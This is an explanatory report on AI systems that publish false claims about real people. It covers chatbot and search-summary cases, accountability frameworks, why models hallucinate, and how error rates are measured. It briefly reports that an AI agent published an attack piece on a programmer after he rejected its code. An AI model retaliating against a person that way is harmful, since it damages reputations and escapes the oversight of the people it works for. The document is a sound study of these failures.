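# Accountability for AI-written public descriptions of people who did not consent

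## What are these descriptions, and who takes part in producing them?

An AI-written description is AI-generated text that makes factual claims about a named real person, including claims about what that person did, wrote, said or thinks. Most of the systems that produce these descriptions are large language models, programs that learn patterns from a very large amount of text and write new text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The descriptions appear in encyclopedia entries, summaries above search results, chatbot answers and, occasionally, news articles. Hardly anyone asks the people described for permission. Much of the text is accurate, but some of it is hallucination, meaning fluent statements that are false or have no support in the system's sources. Readers can't tell these statements from the rest by their wording.

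In 2022, a researcher at Stanford University asked BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot from Meta, "Who is a terrorist?" The chatbot named the researcher's colleague, the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake, and then correctly described her political career, as The New York Times' *AI deception* reported in 2023. The audience for AI-written descriptions has grown a good deal since then. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) reported that more than a billion people use AI Overviews, the company's AI-written search summaries.

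### Four forms

- A chatbot answer, which the system composes when somebody asks. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and got the story of a man convicted of murdering two of his sons, according to a complaint described in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025).
- A search summary, which appears above the ordinary results. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac says that Google's summary falsely listed convictions for sexual offences, in The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025).
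- A standing page or profile, which stays at one address for anyone to read. The *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage found non-existent articles in his entry on Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, and listed them in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026).
- An attribution, a statement that a named person holds a view, said certain words or produced a certain work. The programmer Scott Shambaugh found quotations he never wrote in a news article about him, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

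The forms overlap, since an attribution can appear in any of the others. Savage's entry, for instance, included an accusation against him that was falsely attributed to a named writer at the *National Review*.

What a person can do about an error in a description of them depends largely on its form. A standing page stays the same long enough for its subject and outsiders to check it. Savage went through his entry line by line and found the basic biography accurate, even fuller than Wikipedia's, but the section on controversies was mostly fiction. PolitiFact, the fact-checking site, looked up the source for a line in the singer Feist's entry about her father's death in May 2021 and found a 2017 ranking of Canadian rock songs.

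Grokipedia takes requests for changes through Grok, the AI model that writes it, and a reader using a pseudonym offered to request corrections to the errors Savage had found. Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, reports that Grok rejected her first request, which cited his blog post and asked for whatever corrections it called for. Grok called the request too vague and the post a self-published source from the subject of the article. Savage thought that a reasonable policy in general, but he had to show that an event never took place, which no independent source records. A narrower request succeeded in removing the claim that he had misquoted a plea agreement in an article of July 30, 2020. A Justice Department press release helped show that the agreement did not exist until August 19, and this time Grok accepted his blog post as reliable evidence. Savage eventually got most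 of the other false claims fixed or removed.

A chatbot, by contrast, composes a new answer to each question. It can produce a false statement about someone at any time without that statement being stored anywhere as a record to edit, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* explains. noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, says that OpenAI gave a similar explanation in response to an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth, saying it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it. OpenAI told the BBC that the Holmen answer came from a version of ChatGPT which had since gained online search (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

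The person described may never see the answer. Holmen found his because he looked for it. Schaake could have asked BlenderBot about herself many times without finding hers, because the question that produced it did not contain her name.

Anyone can repeat a search that produced a summary, but Google warns that its systems may respond differently to similar questions that are framed differently. MacIsaac learned of the summary about him when a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with it and cancelled his concert.

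### From source document to reader

Tina Winterlik, a blogger in British Columbia, searched in May 2026 for her own name together with the Cullen Commission, the province's public inquiry into money laundering. The summary Google returned called her an "anti-money laundering activist" and a "prominent citizen advocate" who had attended the hearings. Winterlik (2026) says in *When AI Starts Inventing Your Biography* that she had written blog posts about the inquiry but never attended as a participant or advocate. Because the invented profile is flattering, a filter for criminal accusations would probably let it through.

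It began with source documents, apparently her own posts. She could hardly have prevented the error at that stage, except by denying roles that nobody had yet attributed to her. Whoever sets the rules for choosing sources has more control. A writer in the British magazine Prospect counted the citations on his Grokipedia and Wikipedia pages. On Grokipedia, 23 of 98 led to his personal website, compared with 3 of 29 on Wikipedia, which discourages relying on what people publish about themselves. Self-published material is often the only source on people the press has rarely covered.

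The next component is the model, which its developer (the company that trained it) built before Winterlik typed anything. Google uses a customised version of its Gemini model for search summaries. The developer could have trained the model to leave out any role that the documents do not mention.

In retrieval, the search system fetches documents at the time of the question so that the model can base its answer on them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*, a bad answer means that the system retrieved the wrong material, generated the wrong text from it, or did both. If Winterlik's account is right, the system retrieved material about the right woman and the right inquiry, and the error occurred in generation. The people who run the search system had another chance to stop it. Google uses the term "data voids" for searches on which the web holds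 little good information, and says it has made changes to keep summaries from appearing on them. A search that pairs a blogger's name with a provincial inquiry seems to be one of these.

The publisher is whoever puts the text before other people, which here is again Google. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, applies the same rule using a term from European AI law. When a platform's own AI answers in public, the platform counts as the "deployer", the party using the system under its own authority. So the same company trained the model, fetched the pages and displayed the result, and it could have withheld the summary at any of those points.

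Other descriptions involve more people. The false quotations attributed to Shambaugh appeared in Ars Technica, a technology news site, in an article about an AI agent that had earlier published an attack on him for rejecting its code. Nobody at the site contacted him. He guesses that an AI tool could not open his blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and generated plausible quotations instead. An editor who compared the article with the blog post would have caught the error, whatever the tool's developer might have done. Readers of the agent's attack could not at first find out who was responsible for publishing it, and the agent's operator came forward only later.

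The reader is the last participant. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place. A careful reader can keep an error from spreading or doing damage, but only after the system has produced it. Developers' terms of service nonetheless make users responsible for what the system produces. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that if a chatbot systematically defamed a public figure, these terms would make the users who received the answers liable, a result the paper calls absurd.

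*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how others will use them, while users know their own purposes but may know nothing of the failures. The person described usually knows the facts better than anyone in this chain but has no place in the process. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) sort the participants in AI supply chains into six roles, from suppliers of computing to consumers, and someone whom the output merely describes fits none of these roles. They also explain that it is hard to work backwards from a false sentence because different inputs can lead to the same output and one system's output often becomes another's input.

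### What accountability asks for

Scholars of AI have taken up the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a journalist (*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, 2007). The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Openness alone does not meet this definition, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to answer for it.

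When many people contribute, it becomes hard to say who the actor is. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified this "problem of many hands" in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) revisits those barriers for machine learning. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that many hands make it harder to tell what an actor should answer for, since a fault may lie in the training data or in a later choice about how to use the model.

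For a false description, accountability comes down to three demands, and a person can win one without the others.

The person described can ask for an explanation of how the text was produced. Grokipedia offered none at its launch. 404 Media's *Grokipedia Is the Antithesis of Everything That Makes Wikipedia Good* found no version history and no account of how the system had produced any article. Savage had to work out which real events lay behind the invented ones. Ars Technica gave a better explanation in its *Editor's Note* (2026), which stated two days after publication that an AI tool had generated the quotations, that using them broke the site's written policy and that this was "a serious failure of our standards".

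The person described can also ask for correction. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish "recourse", which halts a harm, from "repair", which corrects it. According to noyb, Holmen has received only recourse. ChatGPT no longer describes him as a murderer now that it searches the web, but noyb argues that the false data may remain in the system.

Correcting a summary does not compensate a person for harm it has already caused, such as a cancelled concert. MacIsaac has sued Google for at least $1.5 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. His claims are allegations, and whether a company must pay in such a case depends on the country's liability rules.

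### Consent, confirmation and notification

All three demands arise after publication. A publisher could also involve the person earlier, in ways that are easy to confuse.

Consent is a person's agreement, given beforehand, that somebody may publish a description of them. Confirmation is the person's statement, after seeing a particular text, that it is accurate. A person can give one without the other. A politician might confirm every date in a profile she would rather keep unpublished, and a scientist might agree to a profile, never see the draft, and later find that it lists a prize he did not win.

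Notification means telling people something without needing a reply. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires an organisation that obtains someone's personal data from another source to tell that person its identity and contact details. This is what "notice" means in data protection, whereas in defamation law it means that the person described tells the publisher a statement is false.

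None of these amounts to accountability on its own. Bovens treats consulting people in advance as participation, which lacks justification, judgement and consequences. A publisher with signed consent for every profile would still be accountable for any that were false.

### Whether anyone should have to ask

Much valuable writing describes people without their permission, so the lack of permission does not in itself make a description wrong. An unauthorised biography, an investigation of a minister or a hostile book review would be worth little if its subject could veto it.

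US regulations normally require researchers to protect the people they study, but *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), from the US health department (HHS), deems journalism, biography, literary criticism and historical scholarship about specific individuals not to be research. HHS explained in draft guidance from 2018 that such work may aim to damage someone's reputation or even make them lose their job, so a duty to minimise risk to the subject would be inappropriate. It gave the example of a biographer who collects facts to show that a person does not deserve their good name. Academe Blog's *United States of America Frees Oral History* (2017) quotes the rule's announcement on the value of holding officials "up for public scrutiny".

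Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people object to unauthorised uses of their name or likeness. In *Drawing Trump Naked*, the legal scholar Thomas Kadri argues for curbing this right where it threatens portrayals of real people in films and art. He starts from the intuition that Mark Zuckerberg should not have been able to block *The Social Network*.

But HHS's reasoning depends on the exempt work aiming for an accurate portrayal based on evidence, in fields that generally have their own codes of ethics. Even a biographer who sets out to ruin someone has at least read the documents and put a name on the work. AI-written descriptions often appear without anyone having checked them, and their subjects may be people like Holmen or Winterlik, whom no biographer would have written about. The public gains little from profiles of such people, who may be the only ones able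 to spot the errors.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case for biography and journalism is a reason not to require consent, because requiring it would let people block unwelcome truths about themselves. The worry about invented facts is a reason to show people the text, which can be done without letting them block it. Ars Technica did not need Shambaugh's permission to write about him, but emailing him the quotations would have exposed them as false.

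## Why do AI systems say false things about real people?

An AI system can describe a person falsely for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. Its training text may never have contained the fact. It may have retrieved accurate pages and combined them wrongly, or retrieved a false page and repeated it. The cause is rarely clear from the output alone, so most explanations of particular cases are informed guesses.

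### Facts that appear only once

The best-developed explanation of why AI systems invent facts is mathematical. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model, which has been trained on a large body of text but not yet tuned to be a useful assistant, will produce errors even if every sentence in its training text is true.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Someone who reads a lot of English can work out the plural of an unfamiliar noun, but can't learn a stranger's birthday from reading unless some text states it. Suppose someone uses the model to sort true birthday statements from false ones, accepting any statement the model gives more than a certain probability. A model that closely matched its training text and generated only true statements would sort them well. But if the text never gives a person's birthday,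 nothing in it distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The sorting fails, so a model that closely matches its training text must also generate errors, at a rate of at least roughly twice the sorting error.

The next step is to estimate how many such people there are, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a sample concern people who come up only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people who have not come up at all. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

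error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays E is 364, so the second term removes about half a percentage point. The third term removes more. With s at 20% and no miscalibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for a hundred million examples but under 8% for one million. The 20% figure is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

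A model can escape the theorem's limit by being miscalibrated. In the weak sense needed here, a model is calibrated if the statements to which it assigns high probability make up the same share of its output as of the training text. Ordinary training pushes models towards calibration. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because the training text contains many statements of people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their limit applies to base models, and a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines the rest would escape it.

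They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the OpenAI researcher who is the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. In a separate test, they asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT got the university right but the title and year wrong. DeepSeek placed it at Harvard in 2005 and Llama, Meta's model, placed it at MIT in 2007, and both gave wrong titles.

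These errors are hard to spot because they are plausible. All three invented titles would suit a machine-learning researcher, since the models had learned what such titles usually look like but not the real title. However, a handful of questions put to models from May 2025 cannot show how often such errors occur.

Developers tune base models further, partly to reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model tuned for high scores will guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than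 90% likely to be right, and a blind guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average.

This argument is based on incentives, and the paper does not include an experiment that trains a model under the new scoring to measure how much hallucination falls. The scoring also penalizes a wrong birthday and an invented criminal conviction equally. Still, the argument is directly relevant to the people described, who lose little when a chatbot declines to answer. A refusal leaves the user who asked without an answer, and the usual tests count only that loss.

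Retrieval helps because a system that can look up a dissertation title does not need to have learned it. None of the three chatbots searched the web in Kalai's test. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but point out that systems still have an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing definite. Biographies are especially likely to contain errors because they include so many facts. If a system gets each of ten independent facts right 90% of the time, only about 35% of its ten-fact biographies will contain no errors.

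### Two people with one name

Even when an AI system retrieves accurate pages, it has to work out whom each page is about. Jeffery Battle, a Maryland man who does business as "The Aerospace Professor", sued Microsoft in July 2023, alleging that its Bing search engine and chatbot confused him with a convicted terrorist.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh ran the search himself and described the result in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*. Bing's summary first described the professor, a veteran and businessman. It then continued "However, Battle was sentenced" and described the crimes of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who tried to join the Taliban shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Volokh knew of no other site that connected the two men. He wrote that the output appeared "at least sometimes".

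Bing took accurate statements about two men named Battle from other sites and combined them as if they described one man. An editor who checked each sentence against its source could have approved the whole paragraph. The editor would also have needed to check whether the sources agreed on something besides the name, such as an age, an occupation or a middle name. An ordinary list of search results causes less of this problem because it keeps the pages separate and leaves readers to decide whether they concern the same man.

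No court has decided whether the summary defamed Battle. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration and paused the lawsuit in the meantime, because Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms of service when he opened an account.

### Reporters who become the criminals

Sometimes the system links the right person to the right events but gets the person's role wrong. Martin Bernklau covered trials in Tübingen, Germany, for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how it presented his articles. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the answer described a 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau who had confessed in court to abusing children. Copilot also said he had escaped from a psychiatric institution and swindled widows,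 and it gave his real address and telephone number. "They were all court cases I wrote about," Bernklau told Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick (2024), in *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals*.

Bernklau's name appeared on years of articles about abuse, violence and fraud. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, suggests in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that words about those subjects therefore became the most likely to follow Bernklau's name. Thorne infers this from how such models generally work, and he did not test it on Copilot.

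Copilot draws on Bing's search results as well as on what its model learned in training, so another possibility is that it retrieved Bernklau's articles and misread them while answering. German newspapers generally withhold a defendant's full name. In a report about "a 54-year-old man", the byline may be the only full name on the page, and a system could easily mistake the reporter's name for the defendant's. Comparing Copilot's answers with search switched on and off would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. If Copilot did misread the articles, giving it more of them would not have helped.

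Other people whose work puts their names next to a crime face the same risk. In 2025 the *Sydney Morning Herald* credited one of its graphic designers for illustrating a story about the killing of a child decades earlier. Google's summaries then named the designer as the alleged murderer, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Google quickly corrected the error. heise online notes that lawyers and judges could be affected too.

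Bernklau had less success, and his attempt at legal action initially failed (Ibrahim, 2026, *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*). Prosecutors rejected his criminal complaint, saying that no real person was the author of the statements. The accusations disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but returned within days. By November 2024, Bernklau said that Copilot blocked his name altogether.

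### Misread sources and bad sources

A citation doesn't guarantee that the cited page supports the claim. The fullest court record of this problem concerns two Munich publishing companies rather than an individual. In January 2026, a Google summary linked them to fraud and subscription traps, citing a law firm's warning that UTS reports was about a different company. Google argued that the summary had a basis, pointing to reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about the publishers' subscriptions and payment demands. The Munich regional court mostly sided with the publishers in a preliminary ruling (LG München I, 2026), which Google says it will appeal.

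The reader of such a summary sees an alarming claim that cites a law firm's page, and the citation makes the claim seem more credible than it would without a source. Only readers who open the page and check which company it names will find the mistake.

In August 2026, vandals edited Wikipedia to report the death of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Google's search displayed the claim, according to OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026). The error was in the source, and the system may have read the page correctly. A system could avoid this kind of error by waiting before it relied on a recent edit, or by requiring a second source before it reported anyone's death. However, waiting would also make it repeat out-of-date pages for longer, such as a staff profile that was accurate in 2019 but gives the wrong employer today.

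### When one AI-written page supports another

Requiring a second source helps only if that source is independent. Thorne advises users to accept a chatbot's claim only after finding three independent sources that agree with it. Suppose a website had copied Google's invented description of Tina Winterlik, the British Columbia blogger, as a "prominent citizen advocate". The next system to search for her would find a page supporting that description, and a second website might copy that system's answer. A reader would then find several pages that agreed, all based on one faulty summary.

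The error can also enter later models through their training text. Kalai and colleagues note that base models may reproduce falsehoods they were trained on, and that later tuning removes only some of them. Correcting an error early is therefore much more useful than correcting it late. Google and Wikipedia could repair a known page when they intervened in the Altman case, but once copies have spread, somebody has to find each one.

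Denials could contribute to the same process. Winterlik had to repeat the invented titles to reject them, and news reports about Bernklau put his name beside the crimes again. A system that confused a reporter with a defendant might also confuse a denial with an admission. The way retrieval and training work suggests this risk, but neither case shows it happening. Tracing a complete loop would require knowing which pages each system used and which of those an AI had written, and publishers seldom disclose AI authorship.

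### What the question contributes

A leading prompt is a question that already contains part of the claim. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed wrongdoing at a subsidiary of the country's central bank. According to UTS's *Test case tanks*, when somebody asked ChatGPT about Hood's role in the scandal, it apparently answered that he was "involved in the payment of bribes". The question was fair, since Hood did have a role, but it invited an answer that implicated him in the wrongdoing.

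In the Munich case, the search paired the company's name with *Betrugsmasche*, German for a fraudulent scheme. A word like that probably steers retrieval towards warnings about fraud, whichever company they concern. The publishers told the court that Google's own autocomplete suggested the word, and Google did not contest this. Someone who only wanted the publisher's website could have accepted the suggestion out of curiosity.

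Bernklau's first query contained only his name and town, so Copilot's answer to it is stronger evidence against the system than its answer to his next question. He then asked whether he was really a convicted father. Copilot confirmed that he was a father and called it unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family, according to a German television report transcribed by the video platform alugha. This answer is more shocking, but the accusation was already part of the conversation.

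A screenshot may show the answer without the earlier messages, in which the user could have supplied the accusation or asked for fiction. Repeating the question does not settle the matter either, because the output changes. The Munich publishers recorded summaries on 20 and 26 January and 10 February. Later searches returned a different text with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Anyone who checked only then would not have found the error and might have doubted that it occurred.

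The best evidence therefore includes the exact wording of the question, the whole conversation, the date and, if possible, a repetition by someone with no stake in the dispute. Volokh's search provided that repetition for Battle. In Munich, Google argued that the publishers' application was too vague because it did not specify the search terms. LG München I disagreed because the publishers had reproduced the text they wanted stopped, which is enough for an order against particular statements. Measuring how much a leading word raises the error rate would require running the same search many times with and without it, and none of the parties to these disputes appears to have done that.

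### Whether a small public record makes errors likelier

The theory of rare facts gives a good reason to expect more errors about little-known people. The 20% in the birthday example is an average, and the error rate varies from person to person. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many texts repeat it. Models are more likely to be wrong about a person whose birthday appears once in an obituary, or nowhere. Merged identities may follow a similar pattern. When one of two namesakes is notorious and the other has a few pages about a small business, most search results for their shared name will concern the notorious one.

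But several of the people in these cases are well known. Google's summary listed "one known sibling, a brother named Ryan and a sister named Jade" for Fintan O'Toole, one of Ireland's best-known columnists, who had never heard of either (O'Toole, 2025). Thousands of pages discuss his opinions, but very few discuss his family. Similarly, Bernklau's name appeared on many articles, but hardly any were about him. A person seems to be better protected when more reliable texts state the particular fact. Pages that merely contain the person's name are a poor substitute, and for a court reporter like Bernklau, more of them may even do harm.

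Fame also gives vandals more reason to post false claims about a person, such as a report that Sam Altman has died. But a famous person's page has more readers who might notice the error.

There is little evidence for the general claim that AI systems make more errors about people with less information online. The New York Times reported that a shortage of online information can produce mashed-up identities, which some researchers call "Frankenpeople", but gave no figures. Kalai and colleagues compare Einstein with Kalai to illustrate their theory, but they don't measure the difference in error rates. Counting the known cases would not help much, because they come disproportionately from people who search for their own names and can get a complaint published. O'Toole, Bernklau and Savage, for example, are all journalists. Someone with no public platform may lose a job over a false summary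 and never learn that it existed, so their case would not appear in any list of incidents.

A proper test would ask a system the same questions about people with different amounts of coverage and check the answers against records the system could not have used. It would need to separate wrong answers from refusals, because a system that declined most questions about obscure people could make fewer false statements about them than about celebrities, even though it had far less information about them.

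## How often are AI-written facts about people wrong?

Published measurements of how often AI systems get facts about people's lives wrong range from 1% to almost 97%. For the low figure, a model that could search the web wrote short biographies of notable people, and a checker judged 1% of the claims false. For the high figure, almost 97% of the anecdotes in one woman's AI-written autobiography had no confirmation in her own records. That figure includes stories that nobody could confirm or refute, so it hardly conflicts with the lower one.

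### Splitting a biography into claims

Few biographies are entirely true or entirely false, so researchers usually grade them claim by claim. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" contains four claims: her birthplace, her birth year, the number of prizes and their field. The last is wrong because one prize was for chemistry, so the sentence scores three out of four.

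Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced this method in *FActScore* (2023). They asked three AI systems for a "bio" of each person on a list. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each answer into single claims. Annotators corrected the split, and other annotators checked every claim against Wikipedia. The systems' scores, meaning the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported, were 42.5, 58.3 and 71.5. More than a quarter of even the best system's claims lacked support in Wikipedia.

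*FActScore* used biographies because their claims are specific and not matters of opinion, and because a list of people can cover many nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. Human annotation was slow, cost about $4 per biography and covered only 183 people, according to *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version. At that price, checking 10,000 profiles would cost $40,000.

An unsupported claim may still be true. If Wikipedia leaves out a scientist's second job, a model that correctly mentions it still loses a point.

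### What has changed since 2023

AI models now do most of the checking. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, OpenAI requested biographies using the FActScore prompts. Its o3 model then listed the claims in each answer and looked them up on the web in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) still used Wikipedia as the standard, but GPT-5.4 labelled the claims, using a copy of the article on each of 682 people.

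OpenAI tested its models with and without web search. The results below come from two of its charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Biography claims wrong, without search | Biography claims wrong, with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | not given |

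Search helped most with the models that were least accurate without it. o4-mini got more than a third of its claims wrong without search, but with search it did slightly better than o3. Newer models weren't always more accurate, since GPT-4o is older than o3 and made far fewer errors. OpenAI has since replaced all four models, so these figures describe the models of 2025.

Part of the fall from 28.5% unsupported claims in 2023 to 1% false claims in 2025 probably comes from a change in how claims were checked. A checker that can search the whole web will find support for true claims that Wikipedia omits, so the same biography would probably score better under the newer method. The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is better evidence of progress, because the same checker graded both.

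That checker makes mistakes too. OpenAI compared a similar checker, used on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with human reviewers, and the two agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found the checker tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. Even so, disagreement on 25% of claims is large compared with an error rate of 1%, and a difference of one percentage point between two models may mean very little.

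A checker that searches the web could also repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. Bing's summary merged Jeffery Battle with a convicted terrorist, and someone checking the claim "Battle was sentenced" would find plenty of accurate news reports about the convicted man that seem to support it.

### What a "hallucination rate" is a share of

OpenAI used to report results on PersonQA, a separate test that asks questions about people and compares the answers with public facts. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had a hallucination rate of 19% on it, according to the technology news site Techzine. OpenAI's o3, released in April, generally made more claims, so it made more correct ones and more false ones. By August, the hallucination section of the GPT-5 system card had no PersonQA results and used the biographies instead.

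The example of o3 shows why it matters how a test treats a refusal to answer. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that are not limited to people. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and declined one. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and declined 52. Their accuracy is almost the same, but o4-mini made nearly three times as many false statements. How large the difference looks depends on what the wrong answers are divided by:

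| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all questions | 75% | 26% |
| questions the model tried to answer | 76% | 54% |
| questions the model did not answer correctly | 99% | 33% |

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the last of these in its AA-Omniscience test and calls it the hallucination rate. It measures how often a model gives an answer when it lacks the correct one.

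This hallucination rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten has a rate of 60%. One that gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on six of the other 60 has a rate of 10%, even though it makes the same number of false statements.

The rate therefore matters little for someone famous, because a leading model can answer most questions about them correctly. It matters much more for someone the model has almost no information about, because it can answer almost no questions about that person correctly. If the SimpleQA rates in the table carried over to such people, o4-mini would invent an answer to almost every question about them and gpt-5-thinking-mini to about one in three. This is a guess, because SimpleQA is not a test about private individuals.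 Still, the wide gap between the models suggests that developers could prevent much of the invention by training models to decline to answer.

### Starting from the person's own record

Besides checking what the model wrote, as FActScore does, researchers can start with known facts about a person and check the biography against them. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* for biographies of 524 computer scientists that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written, using facts collected by an earlier research team.

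In their test, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether a biography was consistent with one collected fact at a time. It judged each pair five times, and the majority decided. Its biography of the mathematician Richard Hamming gave 1945 as the year he joined Bell Labs, but the collected fact gave 1946, so that pair was inconsistent. The same biography was consistent with another fact, which described him as a mathematician who contributed to computer engineering and communications. The test would miss an invented prize if none of the collected facts concerned prizes.

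Cowen-Breen and colleagues give no overall rate of consistency. They were comparing cheap ways to estimate such a rate, and the biographies were one of three test cases. They call the dataset "balanced", which suggests that about half the pairs were inconsistent. That can't be read as an error rate of 50%, because researchers often balance a dataset deliberately and one wrong year is enough to make a pair inconsistent. Using Gemini to grade Gemini's output also carries some risk, since a model may miss the kinds of errors it makes. The evidence that AI judges are reliable here is an earlier finding that ChatGPT agreed with human labellers more than 95% of the time, on 100 examples.

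Heather Renze had a much fuller record to check against, because the AI-written claims were about her own life. In 2025 she used several ChatGPT models to draft a book of 366 first-person entries, each built around an anecdote from her life. She gave the models a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not her records. AI agents then compared each anecdote with her memoirs, talks and published writing, and *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) reports the results.

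The records confirmed 12 of the 366 anecdotes, contradicted 19 (5.2%), and neither confirmed nor contradicted the other 335. Most of those 335 put a real employer, place or acquaintance into a scene for which the auditor found no evidence. Renze's headline figure of 96.7% is the share that failed verification, which includes both the 335 and the 19. She calls only the 19 contradicted anecdotes "fabricated".

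The true share of invented anecdotes is probably much closer to the higher figure. The models could not have known most of her private memories, and asking them for a personal story every day without supplying any is close to asking for fiction. Some inventions recurred through the book, including children she does not have. Most of the confirmed anecdotes were about her public career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee.

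Renze then repeated the exercise for 60 of the days with newer models. Given the same inputs, neither GPT-5.4 nor Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 produced an anecdote that the raters could confirm. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records and an instruction to use only what they supported, the raters confirmed 10 of the 60 anecdotes. The other 83.3% remained unconfirmed, although the raters worked from excerpts and could have missed some supporting evidence.

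The audit covers one person and one unusual kind of writing, so it can't provide a general error rate. Its labels also came from AI. Two other AI raters agreed with the original auditor on 95% and 98% of the days they sampled about whether an anecdote was confirmed, but they agreed much less about how to classify the failures. Renze had to rule on four points herself, and one of her rulings reversed the auditor, which had marked true details of her education as false.

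### Search summaries and the pages they cite

Search summaries may also cite pages that don't support their claims. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of Google's summaries that Oumi, an AI company, ran for the New York Times. Oumi typed SimpleQA questions into Google and saved the summaries and the passages they cited. It then used one AI model to judge the answers and another to compare each claim with the cited passages.

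Of 1,609 summaries written by Google's Gemini 3, 91% answered the question correctly. Only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited passages. Those passages supported 67% of 4,876 individual claims.

The 91% covers only the requested fact. If someone asks when a chemist won a prize, and the summary gives the right year but the wrong employer, it counts as correct, even though the chemist might care more about the employer. The 67% also covers these extra claims, but an unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi could not see all of Gemini's source material, and the evidence may have been elsewhere on the cited page.

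Oumi had also run the test in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the summaries. On 158 questions for which it could compare the older and newer summaries, wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, while correct summaries with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. Readers of the newer summaries are more likely to get the right answer but less able to check it by following the links.

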